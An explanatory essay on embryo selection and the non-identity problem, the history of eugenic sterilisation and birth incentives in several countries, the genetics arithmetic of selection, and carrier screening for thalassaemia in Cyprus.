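# Selecting Who Is Born: Embryo Screening, Eugenic Policy and AI Influence on Reproduction

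## Why a person selected for birth has no complaint

Selecting who is born means influencing which people come into existence, rather than changing the lives of people who exist or would exist anyway. Parents do it when they choose one embryo over another after a genetic test. Governments have done it under the name of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by influencing who is born, by sterilising some citizens under law and paying others to encourage them to have children. Fertility clinics now offer scores that add up many small genetic effects to predict how an embryo may turn out, and some researchers have proposed breeding several generations of embryos in the laboratory before any child is born. Software that pairs couples or ranks their embryos could influence the same choices across a whole population.

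These practices share a moral difficulty. Much of ordinary morality consists of per-person constraints, which are rules against doing certain things to a particular person. Anyone who breaks such a rule gives that person a complaint. The rule against taking a kidney from an unwilling patient, for example, protects the patient even if the kidney would save somebody else. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) notes that many people explain rights this way, as limits on the pursuit of the greatest total benefit. A person who exists only because of a choice is badly placed to make such a complaint about it, however it turned out.

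An act can harm someone who is not yet born. Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through unharmed, so he has harmed that child in the ordinary way. The difficulty arises when the child would not have existed if the act had not been done.

### The girl who could wait and the policy that depletes

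Parfit imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start that affects him badly throughout his life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Most people who consider the case think she should have waited. But Parfit points out that her decision was not worse for her son, because he would never have existed if she had waited. It is natural to tell her that having a baby now will be worse for her child, and the mistake is easy to miss because, before the birth, "her child" can mean any child she might have, while afterwards it refers only to this boy.

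Parfit also discusses a letter to *The Times*. A British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man whose mother was 14 when he was born wrote angrily to ask whether it would have been better if he had never been born. He said that his early years had been hard but his life was now well worth living. Someone might object that his mother violated his right to a good start in life, but Parfit replies that the man is glad she acted as she did and could waive that right. Parfit still thinks it would have been better if she had waited, because of what she could have done for some other child.

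*Energy Policy and the Further Future* (Parfit, 1983) also describes a second girl, who knows that an illness will make her sterile within a year. She too has a child now and gives him a poor start. If nobody else suffers by it, there seems to be nothing to criticise in her choice. Yet it affects her son just as the other girl's choice affects hers. The objection to the girl who could have waited must therefore rest on the alternative she passed up, not on what she did to her own child.

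Parfit then moves from one family to a whole society, which must choose whether to deplete certain resources or conserve them. Under Depletion, the quality of life will be slightly higher than under Conservation for a few centuries, then much lower for many centuries, because later people will have to find substitutes for the depleted resources. Their lives will still be worth living, and none of them would have existed under Conservation, because a choice this large alters whom people marry and when they conceive. David Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, pictures them in the twenty-second century, commuting on foot and reading by candlelight, and having to admit that nobody could have saved the resources for them. Parfit thinks the fall in the quality of life clearly gives some moral reason against Depletion. He calls the need to explain that reason the non-identity problem.

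### The argument in steps

Applied to a selected person, meaning someone who exists because a choice favoured their conception, embryo or birth, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A choice harms a person only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Without the choice, the selected person would never have existed.
3. The selected person's life is worth living, that is, good enough that it is not worse for them than never having existed.
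4. So the choice did not harm the selected person.
5. A choice that does not harm a person breaks no constraint owed to that person.
6. So the choice broke no constraint owed to the selected person, who has no complaint about it.

Parfit avoids relying on either side of a dispute about whether causing someone to have a good life benefits that person. Some people think it does, and others think the idea of such a benefit makes no sense. On either view, the choice was not worse for the person selected. On the first view, that person has something to be grateful for.

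Step 5 often goes unstated, but the argument relies heavily on it. Steps 1 to 4 concern harm, whereas a complaint can concern a broken promise or an insult that did no damage. Philosophers who appeal to the rights of future people reject this step because they think one can wrong a person without leaving that person worse off. Others reject the comparative account of harm in step 1 and hold that a choice can be bad for someone even if no better life was open to them. Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* (2009), disputes the claim that the person would not otherwise have existed. Wolf argues that it relies on too narrow an idea of personal identity, and that on a broader one the same child could be born impaired or healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* (revised 2024) also describes the reply that it is a fallacy to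 think the person's existence more likely under the wrong choice than under the right one. That reply fits only some cases, and it seems not to fit embryo selection, since a clinic that implants one embryo in place of another knows which of them will have the chance to become a person.

People who accept the argument in full disagree about what follows. David Boonin concludes that choices of this kind are permissible, surprising as that may seem. Parfit concludes that a choice can be bad without being bad for anyone, so there must be impersonal reasons, which are reasons to prefer an outcome that don't depend on its being better for any particular person.

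### Why timing alone decides who exists

The step about existence is easiest to see in a clinic, where the embryos can be compared directly, but it also applies to ordinary conception. Each person grew from one egg and one of millions of sperm. If a couple conceive a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg, and if they conceive a month or more later, the egg will be different too. Parfit leaves open whether a child from the same egg and another sperm would be the same person. He claims only that anyone not conceived within a month of the time they actually were would never have existed, which he thinks is true on every plausible theory of identity. Some philosophers believe that Kant could in principle have had other parents, but even they would not say that another couple would in fact have produced him.

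Egg and embryo freezing has created one exception to the argument. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the 14-year-old could now, at least in theory, freeze her eggs or a newly formed embryo and have the same child many years later. When the embryo already exists, delay does not replace one person with another, so a couple who chose a bad time to implant a frozen embryo could not use the argument to defend their choice.

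In ordinary conception, small disturbances are enough to change who is born. Parfit gives the example of the 1974 British miners' strike, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. A policy that alters incomes, working hours or where people live affects the timing of conceptions for as long as it lasts, and also changes who meets whom. Parfit compares the growing share of people who owe their existence to the policy to ripples in a pool, and asks how many people alive today could claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. In the first edition of the book, he supposed that after three centuries everyone in the community would owe their existence to the policy. In a corrected printing of the chapter, Parfit (1984), *The Non-Identity Problem*, he shortened this to one or two centuries.

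Rough arithmetic makes the shorter figure believable. A person can exist only if both of their actual parents do. Suppose a policy disturbs conceptions for one generation only, and 90% of that generation would have been born regardless. If people pair off without regard to this, at most 81% of their children can have two parents who would have existed anyway. Squaring again for each later generation lowers that maximum to 66%, 43%, 19% and then 3%, after five generations or about 150 years. In practice, people marry within their own region and class, which slows the decline, but policies also keep disturbing the timing of conceptions, which speeds it up.

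So nearly every large decision a society takes is, in effect, a decision about who will exist. Most of these decisions have an undirected effect on who is born, while embryo selection has a directed one. A new railway timetable leads to some people being born instead of others, but nobody can predict which people, or whether they will be taller or healthier. Parfit advises that such effects "can be morally ignored", and that one may treat the choice as if the same people would live whatever happened. Directed selection picks people for a trait, so the clinic or the state knows in advance which way the replacements will differ, and if enough births go through the same filter the whole population moves in that direction. Defending eugenics on the grounds that timetables already change who is born confuses these two kinds of effect. Depletion falls somewhere between them, since nobody can foresee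 who will be born under it but anyone can foresee that they will live worse.

The distinction makes no difference to whether the individual has a complaint. The same six steps that rule out a complaint from a man who exists because of an early television shutdown also rule one out from a woman who exists because of an embryo score. Any difference between the two cases lies in their effect on the population, which per-person constraints do not cover.

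### Selecting an embryo and treating one

Parfit illustrates the difference between selecting and treating with two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for Condition J, which gives the child a handicap unless the woman receives a simple treatment. The other would test women before conception for Condition K, which gives the same handicap to any child conceived while the woman has it. Condition K can't be treated but always disappears within two months, so women who have it would be advised to wait. Each programme would reduce the number of children born with the handicap from 2,000 a year to 1,000, but there is money for only one. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for 1,000 children a year, because treatment would have prevented their handicap. If the preconception tests were cancelled instead, 1,000 children a year would be born with the handicap who would not otherwise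 have been born at all.

Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, a position he calls the No-Difference View. McMahan and Savulescu (2023), in *Reasons and Reproduction*, disagree. Editing an embryo's genes can be better for the person who develops from it, because that same person would otherwise have lived with the disorder. Selecting an embryo is never foreseeably better for the person selected. It may be good for her if her life goes well, but "better" requires a comparison, and she would otherwise not have existed. They give the example of Public Health England's advice during the Zika epidemic of 2015–16 that people returning from affected areas wait three months before conceiving. A couple who follow this advice have Hannah instead of Dom, the child they would have conceived at once. The advice was sound, but Hannah is not better off for it, and never existing is not bad for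 Dom.

The same holds for bad outcomes. Suppose, as McMahan and Savulescu do for the sake of argument, that deafness is a disadvantage. Parents who select a deaf embryo over a hearing one do not make their child worse off, and McMahan and Savulescu call the selection a "victimless wrong". Parents who edit a hearing embryo to make it deaf do make a particular person worse off, much as if they had cut an infant's auditory nerves, and that person has a complaint. McMahan and Savulescu accept both impersonal reasons and reasons based on what is better or worse for someone, and they hold that the second kind is generally stronger. For embryos, McMahan thinks the difference in strength is smaller than Savulescu does, because the person affected does not yet exist when the parents choose.

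Several philosophers object that editing is no better for the child either. If the parents had not edited, they might well have discarded the embryo or chosen another, and this child would never have existed. McMahan and Savulescu answer with the case of a child who has a serious disorder. His parents could have edited it away but had a religious objection to editing, and they would have discarded the embryo if they had not been able to implant it unedited. The child can still say that they could have enabled him to live without the disorder, and what they would otherwise have done seems irrelevant.

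The answer is persuasive, but it changes the comparison in step 1 from what *would* have happened to what the parents *could* have done for this child. Step 1 as stated is therefore weaker than the argument needs. The selected person still has no complaint. Nothing the parents could have done would foreseeably have given that person a better start, since their only alternatives were to have someone else or no one.

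Suppose that certain genes dispose people to both artistic creativity and bipolar disorder. One couple has two embryos and selects the one with these genes, hoping for a creative child. Another couple has a single embryo and edits the genes into it. Both children grow up with severe mental illness and little ability to use their talent. Although their lives may be equally hard, only the edited child can say that her parents gave her an illness she could have lived without.

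Whether an edit counts as treatment depends on how much it changes the embryo. McMahan and Savulescu think that a slight change in eye colour preserves the person's identity, whereas a change of biological sex would probably produce a different person. They ask the reader to accept that an edit causing only deafness also preserves identity, and admit that they have no general theory to prove it. A sufficiently radical edit would therefore amount to selecting a different person, who would have no more grounds for complaint than anyone else selected for birth.

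### What the argument leaves untouched

If a disorder makes someone's life so miserable that it is not worth living, step 3 fails and the conclusion no longer follows. McMahan and Savulescu deny that any life can be worse than never existing, but they hold that causing a miserable person to exist is terribly bad for that person, and so harms them. David Heyd thinks existence cannot be compared with nonexistence, and denies that any wrong occurs even in these cases. His position is harder to believe. The dispute affects few actual cases, because most of the conditions that parents screen for, including Down syndrome and hereditary deafness, are compatible with a life that is clearly worth living.

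The argument also assumes that nobody yet exists for the selection to harm. If each person was once an early embryo, then discarding an embryo kills someone very young, and those the clinic did not select would have the complaint.

The argument also does not apply to people who were already alive or would have been born regardless. The law on negligent genetic testing illustrates the difference. In a wrongful life claim, the impaired child sues the doctor or laboratory whose error led to the birth. This claim faces the non-identity problem, because the child would not exist without the error. In a wrongful birth claim, the parents sue for the extra cost of caring for the child. They would have existed either way and the mistake cost them money, so the argument does not block their claim. Brothers and sisters may bear burdens too, and a parent's reproductive choice can injure a neighbour's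 child just as any other choice can.

The same goes for people whom a state prevents from having children. A woman sterilised against her will is worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the state has violated a duty it owed her, whatever is true of the people born in place of the children she would have had.

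## Compulsory sterilisation and birth incentives

Francis Galton, an English statistician and student of heredity, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the science of improving human stock. Galton (1904), in *Eugenics*, defined it as the science of all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race, and of those that develop them to the utmost advantage. Its aim was for "the useful classes" to have more than their share of the next generation's children. This left the means open, and Galton himself put his hopes in social pressure. He thought very few unsuitable marriages would take place if people disapproved of them as some already disapproved of marriages between cousins. According to the historian of biology Paul (2001), in *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics*, Galton thought it far more important to raise the birth rate of the "best stock" than to lower that of the worst, and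 suggested dowries for gifted young women and cheap houses for promising couples.

Galton knew that people disagree about what counts as an improvement. He imagined zoo animals debating morality and agreeing only that it is better to be healthy than sick, vigorous than weak, and well fitted for one's part in life. He thought this agreement was a sufficient basis for eugenics and wanted to leave morals out as far as possible. The legislators who later took up his idea had to list who was unfit, and they included people with epilepsy, alcoholics and people listed mainly because they were poor.

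### What counts as eugenics

Most later definitions of eugenics share a core idea, which Wilkinson and Garrard (2013), in *Eugenics and the Ethics of Selective Reproduction*, describe as the attempt to improve the human gene pool. People who accept this still disagree about whether it includes free choices by parents, and whether it includes avoiding disease or only the pursuit of better-than-normal children. Wilkinson and Garrard point out that people often answer these questions tactically. Someone who wants to protect parental choice may insist that eugenics requires state coercion, while someone who wants to restrict that choice has reason to use the word more broadly.

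Paul finds a similar pattern in how both sides tell the history. Accounts of eugenics usually centre on Nazis and compulsory sterilisation, and the obvious lesson is that the state should keep out of reproduction. That lesson suits enthusiasts for genetic engineering. Many critics tell the same story, even though it undermines their case for the state to regulate or ban the technology.

In *The Lives to Come* (1996), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that once people can learn which genes a fetus carries, some form of eugenics is unavoidable, since even leaving everything to parents affects who is born. He called a system in which parents make their own decisions with the help of genetic tests "laissez-faire eugenics". He preferred "utopian eugenics", which, according to *Ethical Dilemmas*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, would combine reliable tests available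 equally to all citizens with wide public discussion, and would not restrict individual choices. Other philosophers speak of "liberal eugenics". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), its advocates separate it from the older kind on four grounds: it serves the welfare of the child or family instead of the state's, it relies on individual liberty, it allows for different ideas of a good life, and it rests on better science.

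Wilkinson and Garrard include intention in their definition of eugenics. They consider a society in which parents choose freely, without thinking about the gene pool, but together change it much as a deliberate programme would. They do not call this eugenics, because then ordinary evolution would count too. On their account, a couple who only want to spare their own child a disease are not practising eugenics, however many other couples do the same. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means that two clinics with identical effects on a population could be classified differently because their customers had different intentions. The label is therefore a poor guide to how much a practice changes a population and to whether anyone has a complaint about it. Sterilisation laws and payments to favoured mothers, for example, are both eugenics on almost any definition, but they affected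 people very differently.

### Sterilisation laws in the United States, Germany and Sweden

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and more than thirty states eventually had one. Supporters of compulsion argued that Galton's appeal to public opinion would not be enough. *Feeble-mindedness*, an editorial review in the *Journal of Heredity*, described the condition as a largely hereditary defect that threatened to lower the intellectual level of the whole race. The term was a loose label at the time for people thought to be of low intelligence. The editor reasoned that because the condition involved a lack of self-control, nobody could expect people who had it to avoid parenthood voluntarily, and society would have to protect itself.

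The United States Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). A Virginia law of 1924 let the heads of state institutions sterilise inmates they judged to have hereditary insanity or mental defect. The state chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in an institution near Lynchburg, as its test case. Her mother was an inmate too, and witnesses claimed that Buck's baby daughter was also below normal. The Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) notes that testimony from geneticists helped the state to win. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's own lawyer had close ties to the institution and barely defended her, and that her daughter Vivian made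 her school's honour roll before dying at eight.

American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. California sterilised the most, and many of those sterilised there were prisoners, patients in mental institutions or women whom officials considered bad mothers. Involuntary operations continued in several states until the 1970s.

German officials studied the American laws. In 1932, before the Nazis took power, the government drafted a plan for sterilising people with hereditary diseases. According to the medical history *Kallmann Syndrome*, the plan drew on a book about American sterilisation by the eugenicist Harry Laughlin. The Nazi government issued its own law on 14 July 1933. Special courts could order the sterilisation, by force if necessary, of anyone they found to have a listed condition. The list included "congenital feeble-mindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness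 and deafness, and severe alcoholism.

The psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin helped to write the official commentary on the law. He had already tested whether schizophrenia followed the simplest pattern of inheritance, in which a quarter of the children of two unaffected carriers should develop the condition, and found a rate of 5%. According to the history *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’*, this did not change his views, and schizophrenia was included in the law's list of conditions. Psychiatrists then reported their own patients to the authorities, first for sterilisation and later for killing. Thys (2026), in *Was the killing and forced sterilization of psychiatric patients in nazi Germany*, puts the toll at over 400,000 sterilisations and 300,000 deaths.

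Sweden was a democracy with a growing welfare state, and it sterilised people on a comparable scale for its size. Its parliament passed a law in 1934 that allowed doctors to sterilise some mentally ill or disabled people without their consent, and extended it in 1941. Later patients mostly signed their own applications, but some did so under pressure, for instance as a condition of getting an abortion or leaving an institution. The historians Gunnar Broberg and Mattias Tydén count about 63,000 operations between 1935 and 1975, more than nine in ten of them on women. Many were medical or voluntary, so the number of people coerced was lower. In 1999 parliament agreed to compensate people who had been sterilised against their will.

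### Japan's law and the 2024 ruling

Japan passed its Eugenic Protection Act in 1948, after the defeat of Nazi Germany, and kept it until 1996. Its stated aims were to prevent the birth of "inferior descendants" and to protect the health of mothers. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's judgment in *Case seeking state redress* (2024), a doctor could sterilise a person with a listed hereditary condition, or one whose spouse or relative within the fourth degree had such a condition, if the person and any spouse consented. For more serious listed conditions, the doctor applied to a prefectural board, which could approve the operation without the patient's agreement. The Act also allowed sterilisation for leprosy, which is an infection, and a 1952 amendment added mental illness and intellectual disability that were not hereditary, so sterilisation in these cases could not prevent the condition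 from being inherited.

The Ministry of Health and Welfare pressed for more sterilisations. In a 1953 notice, it told prefectural governors that doctors could operate against a patient's wishes, using restraint, anaesthetics or deception where truly unavoidable. In 1954 an official complained that operations had fallen well short of the planned number, and in 1957 another asked the prefectures to meet their budgeted targets. The ministry's records suggest that about 25,000 people had operations under the law. The government classes some 16,500 of these as forced and 8,500 as consenting, according to CathNews' *Japan’s top court rules eugenics law unconstitutional* (2024), though lawyers for the victims dispute the figure of 8,500.

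Some of the people who sued had been sterilised with a parent's consent rather than their own. One woman had lost her hearing through illness at three and married a man who was deaf from birth. When she became pregnant in 1960, her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors performed an abortion and sterilised her, treating the mother's consent as the couple's. Another claimant, whose deafness came from a chronic ear infection, was sterilised in 1968 with his mother's consent. A third, a girl with cerebral palsy, was sterilised at 12 or 13.

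On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the sterilisation provisions had always been unconstitutional, relying on the right not to have one's body invaded against one's will and on the guarantee of equality. The judges held that even asking a person to consent to sterilisation for eugenic reasons was contrary to respect for that person's dignity. Because the law did nothing to ensure that consent was free, they held that operations done with consent also amounted to forced sterilisation.

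The Japanese judges thought a state does wrong even if it merely invites people it considers inferior to be sterilised. This bears on the dispute about liberal eugenics, because it implies that coercion was not the only thing wrong with the old programmes. The online essay *genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, on modern reproductive technology, likewise calls it shallow to say that coercion alone made historical eugenics bad. The ruling doesn't apply to parents who choose among their own embryos, because nobody has asked them to give up having children on the ground that they are defective.

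The government had argued that the claims were past the civil code's 20-year limit, but the court refused to let it use this defence. Many victims had been in no position to sue, and for years after 1996 the state had insisted that the operations were lawful and required no compensation. A 2019 law had offered each victim 3.2 million yen without an admission of liability. The Supreme Court upheld the lower court's far larger awards of 13 million yen to each of the two deaf people who had the operation, 15 million to the claimant with cerebral palsy and 2 million to each spouse. In October 2024 the Japanese parliament passed a law offering 15 million yen to people who had been sterilised and 5 million to their spouses.

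### Selecting against a recessive condition

Supporters of these laws expected them to reduce the number of people with hereditary conditions. For a recessive condition, simple algebra gives an upper limit on what sterilisation can achieve. Each person has two copies of a gene, one from each parent, and develops a recessive condition only if both copies are the harmful variant. Someone with one harmful copy is a healthy carrier.

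Let *q* be the frequency of the variant, meaning the share of all copies of the gene that are harmful. If people pair off at random, a share *q*² of the population is affected, 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers, and the rest have no harmful copy. Now suppose that no affected person ever has a child. All the parents come from the remaining 1 − *q*² of the population, and the only harmful copies among them are in carriers, who pass one on half the time. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

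*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²) = *q* / (1 + *q*).

Each generation adds 1 to the reciprocal, 1/*q*. After *n* generations the frequency is

*q*ₙ = *q* / (1 + *nq*),

and it takes 1/*q* generations to halve.

| Starting frequency *q* | People affected | Healthy carriers | Generations to halve *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 18 in 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

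At 25 to 30 years a generation, ten generations take 250 to 300 years and a hundred take 2,500 to 3,000. Progress is slow because affected people hold only a fraction *q* of the harmful copies. When *q* is 0.01, 99% of the copies are in carriers, whom the sterilisation laws did not cover. The formula also overstates the programme's effect, since it assumes that officials find every affected person before they have children and that new mutations never add harmful copies.

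Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, changed his advice when he worked through arithmetic of this kind. In 1912 he had told the First International Eugenics Congress that feeble-mindedness followed strict Mendelian inheritance and was therefore a promising trait to eliminate by segregating the people who had it. In *Eliminating Feeblemindedness* (1917) he concluded that acting only against affected people would take far too long, and that eugenists would need a way to detect carriers. If 1 person in 100 is affected at the start, the formula gives 22 generations to reach 1 in 1,000 and 90 to reach 1 in 10,000.

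The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher replied to Punnett in *The Elimination of Mental Defect* (1924). Fisher had been a committed eugenist since his student days, and he thought Punnett's long timescales drew attention away from the first few generations, when most of the gain would come. If 1 person in 100 is affected, sterilising all of them lowers *q* from 0.1 to 0.091 in one generation and reduces the number affected by 17%. He also objected to the assumption of random mating. If feeble-minded people tend to marry each other, or marry into families that carry the same variant, affected people have a larger share of the harmful copies and the first reduction is larger.

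Fisher's and Punnett's arithmetic is correct, but Fisher's 17% depends on a recessive condition that affects 1 person in 100, and most real recessive disorders are far rarer. For a condition that affects 1 in 10,000, the same programme cuts the number affected by 2% in the first generation. Neither calculation properly fits feeble-mindedness, because it had no single genetic cause. The diagnosis was given to people with many different disorders, and to some, like Carrie Buck, who seem to have had none.

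In 1930 Frank Gill, the medical superintendent of a Lancashire institution with about 2,500 inmates, reported that very few of their parents could themselves be certified as defective, according to the history *Defective data*. The great majority, he wrote, were decent, self-supporting people to whom no sterilisation law could apply. At the time, the Eugenics Society was campaigning for a law to allow voluntary sterilisation in Britain. Parliament rejected its bill in 1931.

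Punnett proposed looking for carriers. Penrose (1946), a British geneticist who opposed the eugenics movement, estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect, so a state that sterilised every carrier would have to sterilise most of its citizens.

### Schizophrenia in Germany after the war

Nazi Germany came closer than any other country to preventing everyone with a particular diagnosis from having children. *Psychiatric Genocide* (2010), by the psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey and the virologist Robert Yolken, estimates that the regime sterilised or killed between 220,000 and 269,500 people with schizophrenia, or 73% to 100% of those living in Germany between 1939 and 1945. In the post-war surveys the paper gathers, the share of people living with schizophrenia was low, as expected after so many deaths, but the rate of new cases was unexpectedly high.

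Torrey and Yolken's study shows that an attempt to kill or sterilise nearly everyone with schizophrenia produced no collapse in new cases, which counts against the Nazi doctors' belief that they could eradicate the disease. It does not prove, as writers sometimes claim, that the killings and sterilisations had no effect on the genetics of schizophrenia. Germany had no reliable national rate of new cases from before the war, so Torrey and Yolken had to compare local studies by doctors who did not all diagnose schizophrenia in the same way. War and expulsion had also moved millions of people, and many patients had children before the state sterilised them. Estimating how large a fall the Nazi doctors should have expected requires a method suited to conditions influenced by many genes.

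### Singapore's payments and privileges

Eugenists had always wanted to encourage some births as well as prevent others. According to Aylward and colleagues, an early success of the British movement was the extension of income tax rebates to parents, so that children would cost the professional classes less. Fisher wanted family allowances large enough to give parents the same standard of living as childless people with the same income. According to Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, he feared that the low birth rate of the classes he considered most able would eventually bring down civilisation. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane approved of tax relief for parents but mocked the eugenists who opposed help for poor children, writing in 1924 that it was a curious policy to fight the evils of economic inequality by perpetuating it.

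Singapore tried something close to Fisher's idea sixty years later, after a long campaign to reduce births across the whole population. In 1965 Singaporean women were having 4.66 children on average. The government responded with family planning clinics, easier abortion and penalties for large families. AWARE's *Population Position Paper 1988* (1988), by a Singaporean women's group, lists the measures of 1972 and 1973, including higher hospital fees for each further birth, no paid maternity leave after the second child, and lower priority for primary school places for fourth and later children.

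Singapore's birth rate fell, most of all among educated women. In August 1983 the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, warned that graduate women were marrying late or not at all and having too few babies, and that this endangered the country's pool of talent. He believed intelligence was largely inherited. His government then changed its existing rewards and penalties to treat women differently according to their education. Graduate mothers with three or more children received tax relief and priority when registering them for school. Less educated women could receive a cash grant of 10,000 Singapore dollars if they agreed to sterilisation after one or two children. The government also set up an agency to introduce unmarried graduates to each other.

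The reaction was hostile, including among some of the graduates the scheme was meant to favour. In the general election of December 1984, the ruling party's share of the vote fell by nearly 13 percentage points, to about 63%. An unsigned history website, Singapore: The Improbable Nation, treats the scheme as one of the main reasons. Other grievances also mattered, and nobody can say how many votes the scheme lost. The government withdrew the school priority within months. The same site reports that the government also ended the sterilisation grant, but gives no date. By 1987 the overall birth rate had fallen so low that the government reversed its general policy on births and adopted the slogan "Have three or more, if you can afford it". The last clause still favoured the better off, but the policy no longer required a degree.

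### What the breeder's equation predicts

Intelligence, height and the risk of schizophrenia don't depend on a single variant, so the formula for a recessive condition says nothing about them. Animal breeders use another one:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is the gap between a trait's average among parents, weighted by how many children they have, and its average across their whole generation. Heritability here means the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on directly. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The equation multiplies by heritability because parents who stand out usually owe part of their advantage to upbringing or luck, which their children don't inherit.

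If parents, weighted by their number of children, average 0.05 standard deviations (SD) above their generation's mean on a trait with a heritability of 0.5, the next generation's mean rises by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 SD. On an IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points, that is less than 0.4 of a point.

A state would have to do a great deal to produce a differential of even 0.05 SD. If the trait follows a bell curve, sterilising the lowest-scoring 2% of people, with perfect accuracy and before any of them had children, would produce a differential of about that size. So would persuading the top tenth, both men and women, to have nearly 30% more children. By comparison, Germany sterilised about 0.6% of its population, Sweden somewhat under 1% over forty years, and the United States and Japan less than 0.1% each. None of these countries selected people with close to perfect accuracy, and many of those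 they sterilised would have had few children anyway.

Singapore's incentives would have moved the average even less. Suppose that graduates made up 5% of parents and stood 1 SD above the mean for some heritable ability, and that the scheme persuaded them to have 10% more children. The differential would be about 0.005 SD and the response, at a heritability of 0.5, about 0.0025 SD, or 0.04 of an IQ point in a generation. These figures are invented, but more generous ones would still give a small response. The decline that the scheme was meant to prevent would also be slow. If educated people have fewer children and the resulting differential is −0.05 SD, the average falls by 0.025 SD in a generation at the same heritability, which better schooling could easily hide or outweigh. The decline may not occur at all. Bodmer and colleagues report that later data did not support the simple inverse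 link between IQ and number of children on which Fisher had relied.

The equation also gives an estimate of how much the German programme could have reduced schizophrenia. Geneticists often model susceptibility to schizophrenia as a bell curve, in which the 1% of people above some threshold develop the disorder. If none of those people had children, the average susceptibility of parents would be about 0.027 SD below that of their whole generation. Twin studies put the heritability of susceptibility at around 0.8, so the children's average would be about 0.022 SD below that of their parents' generation. The share of people above the threshold would then fall from 1% to about 0.94%. Even sterilising every patient before they had children would have prevented only about 6 of every 100 new cases in the next generation. Post-war surveys could not have detected a change that small, so Torrey and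 Yolken's finding is compatible with schizophrenia being highly heritable.

A response of 0.025 standard deviations per generation would add up to half a standard deviation after twenty generations if the selection pressure continued. But that would take about 500 years, and Singapore's government could not sustain its policy through one election cycle.

### Who had a complaint

People sterilised by a state have the clearest complaint, and no improvement in the next generation would make up for that wrong. Japan has also awarded compensation to the husbands and wives of people it sterilised, recognising that the operation can wrong a spouse too, by taking away the chance to have children within the marriage.

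A larger group was labelled but never sterilised. In Japan, people with a listed condition who escaped the operation still lived for up to 48 years under a law that classed people like them as inferior and aimed to prevent their birth. Vivian Buck also belongs to this group, because a court heard when she was a baby that she was defective. The non-identity argument does not apply to her, since she was already alive, and she could fairly have complained of the label. It is harder to win damages for such a complaint. The successful claimants in Tokyo in 2024 were people who had been sterilised and their spouses or heirs, though the court's finding that the law was discriminatory applied to everyone the law singled out.

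Existing people also had grounds for complaint about Singapore's scheme, though weaker ones. School places were limited, so giving priority to a graduate's third child moved another child down the queue through no fault of their own. The government told women with little schooling that it would rather they stopped having children. They were free to refuse its offer of cash for sterilisation, which makes the offer much less serious than what Japanese doctors did, but a poor woman might accept an irreversible operation for money she needed that year and regret it when her circumstances improved.

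The people born because of these policies are in a different position. A Singaporean might have been born only because her graduate parents wanted the tax relief and better school that came with a third child. She might dislike that reason, but without it they would have stopped at two. A German whose father remarried after the state sterilised his first wife can condemn that crime, but it did not make him worse off, because he would not have been born without it.

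## Thalassaemia screening in Cyprus and sex selection in Asia

Parents who could test a pregnancy and act on the result changed who was born within a few years. Their choices had a much larger effect than government sterilisation programmes, which did little to change the inherited traits of populations. In Cyprus, births of children with thalassaemia, a severe inherited anaemia, have become rare, and doctors in other countries treat the island as a model. In China, India and South Korea, parents used ultrasound scans to avoid having daughters, and their governments tried to stop them.

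### How Cyprus finds carriers

Beta-thalassaemia is a recessive condition that affects haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Affected children cannot make enough healthy red blood cells, and those with the severe form die young without treatment. Regular transfusions keep patients alive but cause iron to build up in the body, so patients also need drugs to remove it before it damages the heart and liver. *The Outcomes of Patients with Haemoglobin Disorders in Cyprus* (Angastiniotis, Christou and colleagues, 2022) reports that healthy carriers make up 12–15% of the population of Cyprus, one of the highest rates in the world.

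In the 1960s, as treatment improved, families had to find blood donors for their own children, and demand for blood grew as more patients survived. The health authorities began screening for carriers of thalassaemia in 1972. The test needs only a blood sample, because carriers have unusually small red cells and a raised level of a minor type of haemoglobin. If only one partner is a carrier, the couple's children may be carriers but will not have the disease. If both are, doctors tell them that each pregnancy has a one in four chance of producing an affected child. The couple can separate, decide against having children, test each pregnancy and end it if the fetus is affected, or take the chance. Cyprus sent couples to Britain for the prenatal test from 1976 and offered it in Cyprus from 1980.

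The Church of Cyprus made screening nearly universal among Greek Cypriots. Cyprus Mail's *Thalassaemia prevention methods need modernising* (2023) reports that in 1983 the Church began asking couples for a certificate before marrying them. The certificate confirms that both partners have been tested and advised but does not give the result, so a priest cannot use it to turn away two carriers. The Church opposes abortion, but couples seeking its certificate learn at the clinic that abortion is an option. In the north, the Turkish Cypriot authorities made premarital testing compulsory by law in 1980. Couples who have children without a church wedding can now miss the test, and the patients' association wants municipalities to issue certificates too.

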